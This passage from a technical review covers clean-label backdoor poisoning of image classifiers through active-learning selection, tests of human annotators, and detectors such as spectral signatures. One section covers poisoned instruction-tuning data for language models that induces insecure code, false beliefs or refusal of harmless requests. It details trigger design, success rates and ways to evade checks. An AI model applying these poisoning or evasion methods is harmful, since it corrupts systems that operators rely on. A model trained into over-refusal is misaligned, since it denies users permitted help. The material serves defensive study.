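A trigger can be plainly visible and still avoid suspicion. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026) used sunglasses, a fake beard, a tennis ball and a phone as triggers. In the paper's example, an employee puts on a special pair of sunglasses, and a facial recognition system mistakes the employee for the company's chief executive. Anyone watching the camera would see a person in sunglasses, which is not evidence of tampering.

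The simplest clean-label version of this attack would add correctly labelled photographs of the chief executive wearing the sunglasses, but in the facial recognition tests, training on target-class images that showed the object never produced a successful attack. In a second set of tests, the researchers pasted the object into animal photographs, and the success rate was at most 0.1 per cent.

The successful attack used training images that did not contain the object. Dao and colleagues added faint noise to 10 per cent of the target class, about 30 images, and left the labels unchanged. They calculated the noise so that training on these images would change the model in much the same way as training on mislabelled photographs of the object. The real object then activated the backdoor when the model was in use. When the whole network was retrained, the best all-round version of the attack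 succeeded 99 per cent of the time with the sunglasses and 100 per cent with the beard. The animal tests were harder because the object could appear anywhere in the picture and at any size, and the attack succeeded 75 per cent of the time with the tennis ball and 62 per cent with the phone.

Dao and colleagues found that the noise in the training images was often noticeable on faces when they only limited the change to each pixel, as they did in the tests above. Their smoother version succeeded 74 per cent of the time with the tennis ball and 66 per cent with the phone, so hiding the noise better reduced the attack's success rate little or not at all. Someone checking carefully for tampering might notice the rougher noise on a large, clear portrait, because skin is smooth and people know what a face should look like.

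The attack is also hard for an outsider to carry out, because the attacker needs access to the training data and has to know the type of network that the victim uses. In tests with the tennis ball, poison made for one type of network succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time on any other type. Poison made for four types at once succeeded between 37 and 94 per cent of the time on those four.

Inspection is difficult because the visible trigger and the poison are in different places. An operator who learned that sunglasses were the trigger and deleted every training photograph of a person wearing them could still leave all of the poison in the data.

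## Simulated active learning: how poison gets selected, and whether another selection rule helps

Annotators label only the images that the acquisition function selects, so a poisoned image that stays in the pool does no harm. In a simulated loop, researchers know which images carry the trigger and can count how many reach the labelled set under each selection rule. These experiments use the dataset's labels instead of annotators' answers, so they provide no evidence about what people would notice.

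### Making a poisoned image look uncertain

Adding a trigger to an image changes the model's prediction and may raise or lower its confidence. In ALA, an attack designed by Zhi and colleagues, the attacker controls this effect. They start with target-class images that are already hard for the current model to classify, and the labels remain correct throughout. They then try slight changes, such as noise, blur or a shift in brightness, and keep the versions with the highest entropy once the trigger is in place.

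The researchers used three sets of small images, each with ten classes: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers). They started with models already trained on clean data. To build the pool, they corrupted test images with effects such as noise and blur until the model misclassified every one. They poisoned 0.5 or 1 per cent of the pool, made each class the target in turn, and compared entropy, margin and least confidence with random selection. In each of ten rounds, the loop selected 1 per cent of the pool.

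These results are for the stripe trigger on CIFAR-10 with 0.5 per cent poison. The untuned images were hard images with the trigger added, and the tuned images were also changed in 15 steps.

| Rule | Selection rate, untuned | Selection rate, tuned | Attack success, untuned | Attack success, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6% | 8.6% | 14.6% | 16.4% |
| Margin | 14.6% | 35.5% | 21.0% | 30.0% |
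| Entropy | 29.1% | 89.4% | 29.7% | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 28.5% | 95.8% | 27.1% | 48.2% |

Random selection picked up slightly less than a tenth of the poison, as expected when the operator labels a tenth of the pool. Least-confidence selection picked up almost all of it, and the attack succeeded about three times as often as with random selection. When the researchers forced all the poison into the first batch, the attack succeeded 46.0 per cent of the time, so better selection could have helped the tuned attack only a little. Accuracy on clean images did not noticeably fall.

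Selecting images by margin let in much less of the poison, probably because the attacker had tuned the images for entropy, which can be high without a near-tie between the top two classes. An attacker who knew that the operator used margin could tune for it instead, but the researchers did not test this.

The paper's abstract reports attack success of up to 94 per cent, a figure that comes from SVHN with 1 per cent poison. In that setting, the attack also succeeded 84 per cent of the time under random selection. SVHN has 26,032 test images, so random selection would have selected only about 29 poisoned ones. The model evidently learns the stripes so easily on SVHN that the selection rule makes little difference, so the CIFAR-10 results are better evidence that selection matters.

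### When selection is not enough

The patch-style attack, based on Turner and colleagues' method, mostly failed. On CIFAR-10 with 0.5 per cent poison, the least-confidence rule selected 89 per cent of the tuned images, but the attack succeeded 27 per cent of the time. Forcing all the poison into the first batch raised the success rate to 55 per cent. The changes that raised the images' uncertainty may have damaged the perturbations the attack depends on. On SVHN, the success rate was about 10 per cent under every selection rule, even with all the poison in the first batch, which may be no higher than a clean model's rate.

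Uncertainty-based rules do not always select more poison than random selection does, either. On Fashion-MNIST, entropy selected only 2 per cent of the untuned patch images over the whole loop, while random selection picked 13 per cent of them. These images carry Turner and colleagues' perturbations, which push a classifier towards a wrong answer, and a confidently wrong model gives a low uncertainty score.

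Zhi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between selection rate and attack success rate for the tuned stripe attack. The data cover ten rounds for each of 12 combinations of rule and tuning. The link is plausible, but results from consecutive rounds are closely related, so these 120 results are weaker evidence for it than 120 independent results would be.

Zhi and colleagues also describe the poison as undetectable to human annotators, but no people took part in the experiments. The stripes had an amplitude of 50, presumably out of 255 brightness levels, five times the largest change the *Checkerboard* attack made to a pixel. Someone checking for tampering might well notice some of the stripes.

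### What the first batch would contain

Zhi and colleagues do not report how much of each batch was poison, but their figures are enough to calculate it:

poison share of the batch = poisoning rate × selection rate ÷ batch fraction.

For tuned stripe images under entropy, 0.5 per cent of the pool was poison, the first batch took 89.4 per cent of it, and the batch was 1 per cent of the pool. The poison share was therefore 0.005 × 0.894 / 0.01, or about 45 per cent. The same calculation for the other rules gives:

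| Rule | First batch, 0.5% poison in the pool | First batch, 1% poison in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Margin | 16% | 25% |
| Entropy | 45% | 73% |
| Least confidence | 48% | 82% |

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the first batch selected by entropy would hold 100 images, about 45 of them poisoned and all of those in the target class. If the other 55 were spread evenly over the ten classes, about 50 of the 100 images would have the same label, where an operator would expect about 10.

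An operator could notice this by counting labels before retraining. The counts would show that one class had suddenly taken over half of the batch, even though a correct label doesn't help in judging a single image. If all ten classes were equally likely, fewer than one in a thousand clean batches would contain more than 20 images of a given class. Real batches are less even, because uncertainty-based rules favour classes that the model confuses, such as cats and dogs. So the operator would need to compare each batch with earlier ones, and the first batch after a change in the data has no good comparison.

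The attacker could spread the poison over several rounds. With five poisoned images per batch, the target class would have about 15 images instead of 10, and a clean batch contains at least 15 images of a given class about 7 per cent of the time. Ten rounds would still admit 50 poisoned images. A running total for each class would make the excess easier to see, because after 1,000 labels the target class would have about 145 images where the operator expected 100, give or take about 10. The attacker might hide this excess too by adding hard but unaltered images from other classes, though these could displace some of the poisoned images from the batch.

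Spreading the poison across rounds also makes the attack harder. The poison has to score well under the current model, so the attacker needs access to each new version, and images that arrive late influence fewer rounds of training. Counting labels would therefore limit how fast an attacker can add poison, but it would not stop an attack that needs only a few images.

When the count does raise an alarm, the operator knows which class to inspect. In this example, about 90 per cent of the images labelled with the target class would be poisoned, so a visible trigger would appear repeatedly when the operator viewed them together. However, so much poison in one class can mislead automatic detectors that rely on most of a class being clean.

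### Attackers who have to guess the model

Zhi and colleagues assume an attacker who can inspect the current model. When they tuned the poison on one model and used it against another, the selection rate and the attack success rate both fell to about the level of random selection, even when the two models differed only in their random starting values. Common methods for making attacks transfer between models did not help. The researchers give no figures for these tests. Their explanation is that models with similar accuracy are unsure about different images.

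Keeping the model private is therefore a useful defence against this attack. Hiding only the parameters may not be enough, because the search for uncertain versions of an image uses only the model's scores. An attacker who could see class probabilities could run it from outside. With the experiment's settings, five steps of tuning would mean scoring about 500 versions of each image, or 25,000 for 50 images. Operators can make this harder by returning only the predicted class, or by limiting and monitoring queries.

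Delaying the selection of new contributions may also help. Under entropy, the first batch contained 89.4 per cent of the tuned stripe images, and the next nine batches added none, though random selection would have picked about 9 per cent of those left over. Zhi and colleagues suggest that retraining moves the model's decision boundaries, so that images tuned for the old model no longer look uncertain. The results do not prove this explanation, because the images left over were also the ones that had scored lowest to begin with. If it is right, an operator could hold new contributions back until the model had been retrained at least once, but these experiments did not include such a delay.

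Neither defence works well if much of the model is public. Teams with little data often use a public network, trained on other images, as a fixed feature extractor and train only a small classifier on its features. Müller and Böttinger (2021) attacked this arrangement in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* by altering images from all the classes so that the extractor gave them nearly the same features. The attacker knew the extractor but not the classifier or the acquisition function.

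The classifier could not tell the altered images apart, yet their correct labels differed, so it stayed uncertain about them. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, clean images outnumbered the 500 poisoned ones by about eight to one. A model that started with 20 clean labels still selected only poisoned images for its next 500 label requests. Its accuracy was 35 per cent, compared with 86 per cent without the attack. A slightly larger classifier selected 86 per cent of the poisoned images, and its accuracy fell only to 70 per cent.

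This attack plants no backdoor, and an operator would see the fall in accuracy. It also depends on conflicting labels from several classes, while clean-label backdoor poison comes from one class, so the attack's selection rates may not apply to backdoors. It does show that an attacker can take over the labelling budget without knowing the acquisition function.

Müller and Böttinger report that retraining the feature extractor along with the classifier stopped the attack completely. But retraining both takes many labels, which an active learner lacks at the start, and a large network can overfit a small dataset. A rule that selects varied samples might defend against this particular attack with fewer labels, because the poisoned images are almost identical in the feature space and the rule would be unlikely to pick more than a few.

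### Tampering before or after selection

An attacker who can alter images after they are selected does not need to influence the selection rule. *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning* (Mendez, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, mostly studies this situation, which could arise if an operator outsources labelling. Such an attacker has more power than an outsider who only contributes samples.

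Mendez trained a small convolutional network and two larger ones, ResNet-18 and Inception-v3, on handwritten digits, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. Each model started with about 2 per cent of the data labelled. It then selected the 500 to 1,500 images with its least confident predictions per round, for up to 15 rounds.

One experiment compared tampering before and after selection, using the small network and 1,500 images per round. Mendez used two triggers, faint learned noise and a slight warping of the image. With 1 per cent poison, the attack success rates were:

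| Data | Trigger | Poison added before selection | Poison added after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Noise | 87% | 99.7% |
| Handwritten digits | Warping | 99% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | Noise | 54% | 75% |
| Traffic signs | Warping | 63% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 81% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10 | Warping | 51% | 89% |

Tampering after selection also worked better in all six comparisons with 5 per cent poison. At 1 per cent on CIFAR-10, one attacker poisoned 474 images across the whole pool and the other poisoned 225 in the selected batches. But if the selection rule had treated poisoned and clean images alike, it would also have selected about 225 of the 474. The pool attacker's lower success rates suggest that the rule selected fewer of them, or selected them later. Mendez does not report selection rates, so this is a guess.

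The results also varied a good deal. With noise on handwritten digits, for example, raising the poison in the pool from 1 to 5 per cent lowered the success rate from 87 to 62 per cent. The poisoned examples in this comparison also apparently had altered labels, which an outsider could not arrange if independent annotators labelled the data.

Mendez tested clean-label poison separately, again adding it after selection. The attacker could alter only selected images from the target class. With the warping trigger and the small network, poisoning up to 5 per cent of each batch gave success rates of 95 per cent on digits, 92 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 44 per cent on traffic signs. The noise trigger succeeded less than 0.1 per cent of the time on traffic signs against ResNet-18. The traffic-sign dataset has 43 classes, so a batch of 1,500 would contain only about 35 images of an average class, fewer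 than half of the 75 the attacker was allowed to poison. A rule that selects few target-class images can therefore limit even an attacker who tampers after selection.

Another of Mendez's findings seems to contradict the argument that hard images make the best poison. In a dirty-label experiment, where the poisoned images were given wrong labels, ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 new images per round, 5 per cent of them poisoned. The attack succeeded 85 per cent of the time when the poisoned images were the selected ones the model was most confident about, and 6 per cent of the time when they were the ones it was least confident about. The logistic model described earlier explains the difference. A model learns the trigger best from a sample whose label it gives little probability, which means an image it confidently recognises if the label is wrong, but an image it misclassifies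 if the label is right. Results from dirty-label attacks are therefore a poor guide to which images an outsider would poison.

The attack success rate usually rose fastest in the first five to ten rounds, so Mendez recommends checking early batches with particular care. The thesis does not test any defences, but it repeats a warning from *Double-Cross*, an earlier attack on active learning, that filtering out unusual samples would remove many of the uncertain ones that the loop needs.

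### Random selection and its price

If an operator picks images at random, an attacker cannot tune an image to make it more likely to be picked, and the share of poison in the labelled set will on average match its share in the pool. The usual objection is that the operator then needs more labels to reach the same accuracy.

In Zhi and colleagues' experiments, this cost was small. With 0.5 per cent tuned stripe poison, accuracy on clean pool images at the end of the loop was:

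| Rule | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 57.8% | 50.1% | 62.1% |
| Margin | 57.2% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
| Entropy | 55.2% | 52.5% | 62.1% |
| Least confidence | 56.6% | 53.0% | 62.1% |

Random selection did best on CIFAR-10 and was 2 to 3 points behind the other rules on Fashion-MNIST. But the test favoured random selection, because the model had initially misclassified every image in the pool and could learn something new even from randomly chosen ones. In an ordinary pool, the model already classifies most images correctly, and random selection uses much of the labelling budget on them. In the toy problem from Settles, uncertainty-based selection gave much higher accuracy than random selection with the same number of labels.

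Random selection removes the attacker's advantage in getting poison selected, but some is still selected by chance. With 0.5 per cent poison in the pool, 1,000 randomly selected images would include about five poisoned ones, or about ten if the operator had to label twice as many images to reach the same accuracy. That was too few for the stripe attack to work well on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN the attack succeeded 65 per cent of the time under random selection at this poisoning rate. The operator therefore still needs a defence against the poison that gets selected.

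### Mixing random and uncertain choices

An operator can select some samples at random and the rest by uncertainty. *Adversarial Learning* tested this mix in 2017 against an attack that lowered accuracy but planted no backdoor. The classifier was a linear model with two classes, and in the more realistic of two tests it had to tell handwritten fives from sixes. In each round, the attacker added the one sample exactly on the decision boundary that was expected to help the model least.

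Uncertainty sampling alone selected the attacker's sample every time. The mixed rules used uncertainty with probability 1 − p and another criterion with probability p, either random choice or expected utility, which estimates how much a new label would improve the model's predictions. Accuracy under attack improved as p rose from 0.25 to 0.75, and the mixed rules all performed about equally well when there was no attack.

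Each unmixed rule had a weakness. On the digits, uncertainty sampling did best without an attack but worst under attack. Random selection withstood the attack but did worse than uncertainty sampling without one. Expected utility learned fastest at first, then settled on a poorer boundary because it took too many samples from one class. The averages come from only ten trials, with classifiers much simpler than today's image networks.

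These results are encouraging for defense against attacks on accuracy, where each poisoned sample the operator avoids reduces the harm. None of these experiments tested mixed selection against a backdoor. A backdoor may need only a few samples, so reducing the share of poison may not stop it. Mixing may also remove less poison than expected from p when the operator selects a whole batch at once. Suppose half of the 100 places in the earlier example go to random images and the other 50 to the images with the highest entropy. About 22 of the 45 poisoned images would still get in if they were spread evenly through the original top 100, and all 45 would if tuning had put them in the top 50.

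### Requiring two scores to agree

Zhi and colleagues suggest combining several acquisition functions, or switching between them at random, so that the attacker has no single rule to tune for, but they did not test this. Their results suggest the choice of rules would matter a great deal. Least confidence selected even more of the images tuned for entropy than entropy itself did, so combining those two rules would offer little protection. Margin selected far fewer of these images.

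*Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar defence for language models. Developers train these models to follow instructions on example requests and answers, and often use an automatic score to choose the best examples. In the attack studied, a supplier writes several versions of a harmful example and submits the one with the highest score. The selection problem is the same as in active learning, although the examples already have answers, so no human labels them, and the harm is general bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, with no hidden trigger.

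Ren and colleagues measure how overrepresented poison is in the selected batch by its enrichment, which is its share of the batch divided by its share of the pool. This equals the selection rate (the fraction of the poison that is selected) divided by the fraction of the pool that the developer selects. Multiplying enrichment by the poisoning rate gives the poison share of the batch. In the first batch of the CIFAR-10 example, enrichment under entropy was 0.894 / 0.01, or about 89.

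Enrichment cannot exceed 1 divided by the selected fraction, so figures from different selection budgets are not directly comparable. Ren and colleagues usually selected 15 per cent of the pool, which gives a maximum of 6.67. Insecure code reached this maximum because selecting by a score meant to measure quality picked all 93 poisoned examples, while selecting by a score based on difficulty picked none. The pattern reversed for examples that teach a model to refuse harmless requests, with enrichment of 0.93 under the quality score and 6.07 under the difficulty score. A developer therefore could not make the system safe by switching to the score that had stopped an earlier attack.

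In one test, random selection lowered enrichment to 1.11 and cut refusals of harmless requests from 19 to 1 per cent. Another test compared two training sets that each contained 200 examples with false facts, chosen by score in one set and at random in the other. Accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell by 5.5 points with both sets. Each set was used for only one training run, but the result suggests that selection by score did harm by letting in more poisoned examples, and that each of these was no more harmful than one chosen at random.

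The researchers' defence, CONCERT, ranks every example by two scores that tend to disagree and uses the worse of the two ranks, so an example is selected only if it does well on both. This reduced enrichment from 6.67 to 0 for insecure code and from 3.59 to 0.67 for false facts. The attacked model wrote insecure code in 41 to 56 of 90 test cases without the defence, depending on the run, and in none with it. The developer also kept about 90 per cent or more of the valuable clean examples, compared with 51 to 60 per cent after switching to the other score alone.

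Ren and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. The attacker chose examples for their combined rank, but still got no insecure code selected and raised the enrichment of false facts only from 0.44 to 0.56. However, the attacker could only choose among examples that a fixed generator had produced. An attacker who wrote new examples with both scores in mind might do better.

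CONCERT also checks whether the system selects one supplier's examples more often than chance would explain. In active learning, this check could run before anyone labels an image. If a single contributor had supplied the 50 poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 example, random selection would pick about one of them every two batches, so 45 in the first batch would be obvious. But an honest contributor who photographs signs at night would also be selected unusually often, so an alarm would be a reason to investigate but not proof of an attack. The check is also weaker when the attacker uses several accounts. With the poison split among six suppliers, the stricter version of the test detected the attack 29 per cent of the time for false facts and 17 per cent for insecure code.

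To use the two-score defence in active learning, an operator would need two scores that are not closely related. Entropy and least confidence are both calculated from the same prediction, so an image tuned to score high on one will often score high on the other. A separately trained model might provide a better second score, since Zhi and colleagues' poison lost its advantage on a model with different random starting values. The operator would send an image to annotators only if both models gave it a high uncertainty score. This would roughly double the computation needed for training, and an attacker with access to both models could try to make images that score high on both.

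The two models should not simply vote on which images to label. An image tuned to make one model uncertain may leave another confident, and a committee-based rule, which selects images the models disagree on, could then send that image to the annotators.

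## A test with paid annotators on a commercial labelling service

The simulated loops took each image's label from the dataset, so they could not show how people would label an image that carries a trigger. In *Double-Cross Attacks*, Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021) simulated a clean-label backdoor attack on active learning, then tested this in June 2020 by sending some of the poisoned images to paid workers through a commercial labelling service.

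### The attack in simulation

The attacker adds the same faint noise pattern to many real photographs of the target class. The pattern has to make the model unsure enough to select the photographs for labelling, and the model has to learn it during retraining. It also has to be faint enough for annotators to give the photographs their usual label. A stronger pattern is easier to learn but also easier to see, so the researchers used a brighter version when attacking the finished model than in the training images. This raised the attack's success rate.

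The simulated system was stream-based and sent an image for labelling if its margin was below 0.3. On ImageNet, with target classes picked at random, the attack succeeded over 90 per cent of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall, and poisoned images made up less than 0.1 per cent of the training images.

That percentage understates the size of the attack. In one example, the model trained on 778 triggered images out of 1.2 million. An average ImageNet class has only about 1,300 images, so the poison amounted to about 60 per cent of a class. The success rate was still reasonably high with 512 triggered images and lower with 256. Adding 256 in each of two rounds worked better than adding 512 in one round.

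The attack was less successful on smaller images. After 50 rounds of retraining, the average success rate over ten target classes was 68 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on SVHN. Each round included an average of 28 triggered images on CIFAR-10 and 283 on SVHN. According to Mendez, the researchers put the trigger on every image of the target class to see which the system would select. If so, the system selected only about 0.6 per cent of them per round on CIFAR-10 and 4 per cent on SVHN, but this is weak protection when the attacker can keep submitting images.

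Hiding the model's confidences did not prevent the attack either. In the CIFAR-10 and SVHN tests, the attacker saw only the predicted class, did not know the acquisition function, and treated a wrong prediction as a sign that the model's confidence was probably low. However, making a trigger took up to about 520,000 queries, which an operator could notice or block. When the researchers stopped this process early, the model could often still learn the trigger, but the trigger was harder to hide. A limit on queries might therefore be most useful alongside a tampering check.

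### How the workers labelled the images

SageMaker is Amazon's service for building machine-learning models. In 2020, its customers could send images to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues connected their own ImageNet classifier to SageMaker and kept the default settings where they could. By default, the system sent an image to the workers if its margin was below 0.5.

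Every triggered image met this condition, which was almost guaranteed because the researchers reused images from their simulations, where the limit had been a stricter 0.3. The test therefore shows that the default threshold did not stop images already known to make the model unsure, but it does not measure what share of an attacker's submissions would get through.

The researchers prepared two sets of the same 500 photographs, with 100 each of motor homes, Rottweilers, crayfish, hummingbirds and great grey owls. The first three were target classes, and in each set 35 images of each target class carried a trigger, making 210 of the 1,000 images in total. The triggers in one set came from an attacker who could see the model's confidences, and those in the other came from an attacker who could see only its answers.

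Three workers labelled each image, choosing one of the five classes or "unsure". Amazon's guidelines for setting up such tasks did not mention malicious images, so the researchers gave the workers no warning about tampering. All 3,000 answers came back in less than an hour.

The annotators gave triggered images the label the attacker wanted 98.1 per cent of the time, and gave clean images the correct label 99.1 per cent of the time. In the odds formula given earlier, the fraction is 0.981 / 0.991, or about 0.99. An operator who sees that an image received the expected label therefore learns almost nothing about whether it carries a trigger.

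The researchers published percentages for each target class. These are the numbers of images that match them:

| Class | What the attacker could see | Triggered images marked "unsure" | Clean images marked "unsure" | Clean images put in a wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor home | Confidences | 0 of 35 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Motor home | Answers only | 0 of 35 | 0 of 65 | 1 |
| Rottweiler | Confidences | 0 of 35 | 1 of 65 | 0 |
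| Rottweiler | Answers only | 0 of 35 | 0 of 65 | 1 |
| Crayfish | Confidences | 1 of 35 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Crayfish | Answers only | 3 of 35 | 0 of 65 | 0 |

No triggered image ended up in a wrong class. The attacker's only failures were four crayfish images marked "unsure". Three of these were in one condition, where they made up 8.6 per cent of the triggered images.

### Whether hesitation could serve as a warning

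The crayfish result is weak evidence that a trigger can make people hesitate even when it does not make them choose a wrong class. If workers had marked three of the 100 crayfish images "unsure" at random, all three would have been triggered images about 4 per cent of the time. This is also the most striking of six comparisons, and the only Rottweiler image marked "unsure" was clean. Over the three target classes, workers marked 1.9 per cent of triggered images and 0.3 per cent of clean ones "unsure". A new test would need roughly 600 triggered and 600 clean images to have a good chance of confirming a difference that small.

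Even if the difference is real, discarding every "unsure" image would still leave 32 of the 35 triggered crayfish in the most favourable condition. Workers in a real loop would probably also be unsure about more of the clean images, since the researchers do not report choosing their clean images for uncertainty.

Hesitation might be more useful for choosing a few images to inspect closely. An expert could enlarge the three crayfish photographs and check them for tampering. All the poisoned images in this attack carry the same pattern, so an expert who found it in one image could search for it in the rest.

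The published figures may also understate how often workers hesitated. According to *Enhanced data labeling*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, the labelling service by default has three workers label each image and merges their answers into one label, taking account of each worker's estimated accuracy. If it did so in 2020, a single "unsure" answer could have disappeared when the other two workers named the right class. The service also stores the individual answers, so an operator could count every "unsure" without paying for more labels.

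An attacker could try to avoid the warning by using a fainter trigger. For one class of dog, the toy terrier, the researchers found that a fainter trigger could still reach a high success rate if the model retrained on poisoned images for more rounds.

### Limits of the test

The workers' task was easy because few people would confuse a crayfish with an owl, even in a noisy photograph. Workers who had to tell apart ImageNet's many dog breeds might have made more mistakes or chosen "unsure" more often when fine details were hard to see.

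The test is also weak evidence of how visible the triggers were. A worker who noticed strange noise in an image of a Rottweiler would still have labelled it "Rottweiler", because the task offered no way to report tampering. People might have reported more tampering if asked to look for it, although the professional inspectors in Zeng and colleagues' experiment were asked to look and caught under 14 per cent of clean-label poison.

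The researchers attacked their own model through their own account, so they did not have to get images into somebody else's data. They also did not retrain the model on the labels the workers returned. The claim that the backdoor would have worked rests on the simulations, in which the same kind of triggered images had correct labels. This is a reasonable inference, since the workers labelled nearly all of the triggered images correctly. But SageMaker's full process differed from the simulations because, at the time, it also labelled images itself when the model was confident about them, and added these to the next round of training.

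### Training annotators to recognise triggers

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues considered teaching annotators to spot triggers but did not test it. They show an image that looks normal at its usual size but has a visible pattern when enlarged, so a trained annotator with time to zoom in might notice it. They think it would be difficult to describe the pattern well enough for people to look for it, because the attacker can keep changing its appearance.

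*WaNet* tested how well people can spot its warping attack when they know what to look for. The researchers explained the attack to 40 people, then asked them whether each of 50 traffic-sign images, half of them warped, was genuine. They mistook 38.6 per cent of the warped images for genuine ones. Some noticed, for instance, that a circular sign was not quite round. The participants did much better on older kinds of trigger, where at most about 7 per cent of their answers were wrong.

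The participants caught 61 per cent of the poisoned images, a great improvement on the results for clean-label poison described earlier. But their overall error rate of 28 per cent means that they also flagged about 17 per cent of the clean images. If 10 of 1,000 images were poisoned, people with these error rates would flag about 6 of the poisoned images and 172 clean ones.

General advice about triggers may help annotators less than an explanation of the particular attack. The participants in Xiang and colleagues' experiment had learned what triggers typically look like and still did no better than chance. But the two experiments used different triggers and images, and neither included an untrained group, so comparing them does not show how much the training helped. The operator of a real system also would not know which attack to explain.

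If a trigger has turned up in the data, an operator can show annotators that example and ask them to look for more. Training annotators this way would help clean up after a known attack, but the operator would still need another way to find the first example.

### How the service works now

SageMaker's labelling service, Ground Truth, still combines human and automatic labels. According to AWS's *Automate data labeling*, workers first label a random sample of images, which the service uses to train and test a model. The service then sets a confidence threshold at which at least 95 per cent of the model's labels should match those that people would give. Images above the threshold receive the model's label, and some low-confidence images go to workers. The process repeats until every image has a label or the customer's budget runs out.

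Customers can also use their own model, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues did. In an example from AWS's *Bring your own model for Amazon SageMaker labeling workflows with active learning*, people labelled 52 per cent of a set of news articles and the model labelled the rest.

Automatic labelling creates a risk that ordinary active learning does not have, because an image not selected for human labelling can enter the finished dataset with a label nobody has checked. According to the current documentation, Ground Truth updates its own model with human labels only, but a customer who trains another model on the finished dataset also uses the automatic labels.

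This could turn a clean-label attack into a dirty-label one. If workers correctly labelled enough stickered speed-limit signs, the labelling model could learn the backdoor. It might then confidently label a stickered stop sign "speed limit", and the image would enter the dataset with that wrong label. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues noted that an attacker might exploit automatic labels but did not test this.

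A label check could catch some of these mistakes without revealing the attack. AWS recommends testing a model on a representative sample, such as a random one, before using it without further training. If a trigger made 50 of 5,000 automatic labels wrong, a random check of 200 would find about two of them. An operator could easily mistake these for ordinary errors, since the 95 per cent standard allows up to ten in a sample of that size. The operator would be more likely to notice the attack by checking whether the wrongly labelled images shared a pattern.

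Nobody can now repeat the 2020 test with the same workforce. According to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), the marketplace closed permanently on 30 September 2026, and Ground Truth customers can no longer use its workers. Ground Truth has also stopped accepting new customers, but existing ones could run a similar test with their own staff or a labelling company.

The later active learning studies by Zhi and colleagues and by Mendez did not use human annotators, so the 2020 test remains the main direct evidence of how people label triggered images in an active learning service.

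## Detector benchmarks without trusted examples

Even if annotators overlook a trigger, it has to affect the model for the backdoor to work. Several detectors therefore examine the numbers a trained network calculates from each image. The simplest detectors use only the suspect dataset, so the operator needs no examples known to be clean or poisoned. The operator then removes the flagged samples and retrains the model on the rest, a process called data sanitisation.

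A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, which its last layer uses to choose a class. If the network recognises some speed-limit signs by a sticker and the others by their shape and number, the two groups should have different features. The operator usually has to train a model on the poisoned data before the difference appears.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction in which the features of one class vary most. For the speed-limit class, the steps are:

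1. Average. Calculate μ, the mean of the features of all images labelled "speed limit".
2. Centre. Subtract μ from the features of each image, r.
3. Find the top direction. Calculate v, the direction of length 1 along which the centred features vary most.
4. Score. Give each image the score s = ((r − μ)·v)².
5. Remove. Discard the images with the highest scores, up to 1.5 times the largest number that the attacker could have poisoned.

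The operator repeats this for every class, because the target class is unknown, and then retrains the network from scratch.

Suppose the sticker affects a single feature, which is 0 for ordinary signs and 10 for stickered ones, and that this feature varies more than any other. If 5 of 100 signs have the sticker, the mean is 0.5. Stickered signs score (10 − 0.5)², or about 90, and ordinary signs score (0 − 0.5)², or 0.25.

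The method fails if something else causes more variance than the sticker. The sticker adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance (4.75 in this example), where ε is the poisoned share of the class and D is the distance between the two groups' means. If fog makes another feature vary by more than this, v aligns with that feature and foggy signs get the highest scores.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups if the poisoned fraction ε is below one half and the distance D between the group means satisfies D² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group. The proof therefore requires D to be about 11σ with 5 per cent poison and more than 24σ with 1 per cent, though the method can also work with less separation.

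In tests on CIFAR-10 with 250 or 500 poisoned images in a class, all with wrong labels, one round of removal usually left fewer than ten of them. After retraining, the attack succeeded about as rarely as it did on a clean network.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, divide each class into two groups. They compress the features into a few dimensions and apply k-means, which places two centres among the images and assigns each image to the nearer one. K-means produces two groups even in a clean class, so the operator needs another test to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The paper proposes three:

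- Size. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, while poison formed a smaller group. A group is suspicious if it is no larger than the share an attacker could have poisoned.
- Separation. A silhouette score measures how distinct the two groups are. If it is high, the smaller group is suspicious.
- Reclassification. The operator trains a new model without one group, then uses it to classify that group. If the model mostly chooses another class, the group is suspicious.

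The reclassification test suits dirty-label poison, where the label is wrong. A new model would classify a stop sign labelled "speed limit" as a stop sign, and the mismatch would expose the poison. But if the poison were a real speed-limit sign with a sticker on it, the model would put it in the speed-limit class and it would pass. The test might still catch Turner and colleagues' correctly labelled poison, because its perturbations push a classifier towards another class.

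Chen and colleagues also suggest showing the operator a mosaic of each suspicious group. In their road-sign example, the mosaic showed stop signs with a sticky note on them, all labelled as speed-limit signs. With clean-label poison the labels would be right, so the mosaic would help only if the operator could see the trigger.

### Deep k-nearest neighbours

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, compare each image's label with the labels of the k images whose features are closest to its own. They discard the image if its label is not the most common among these neighbours.

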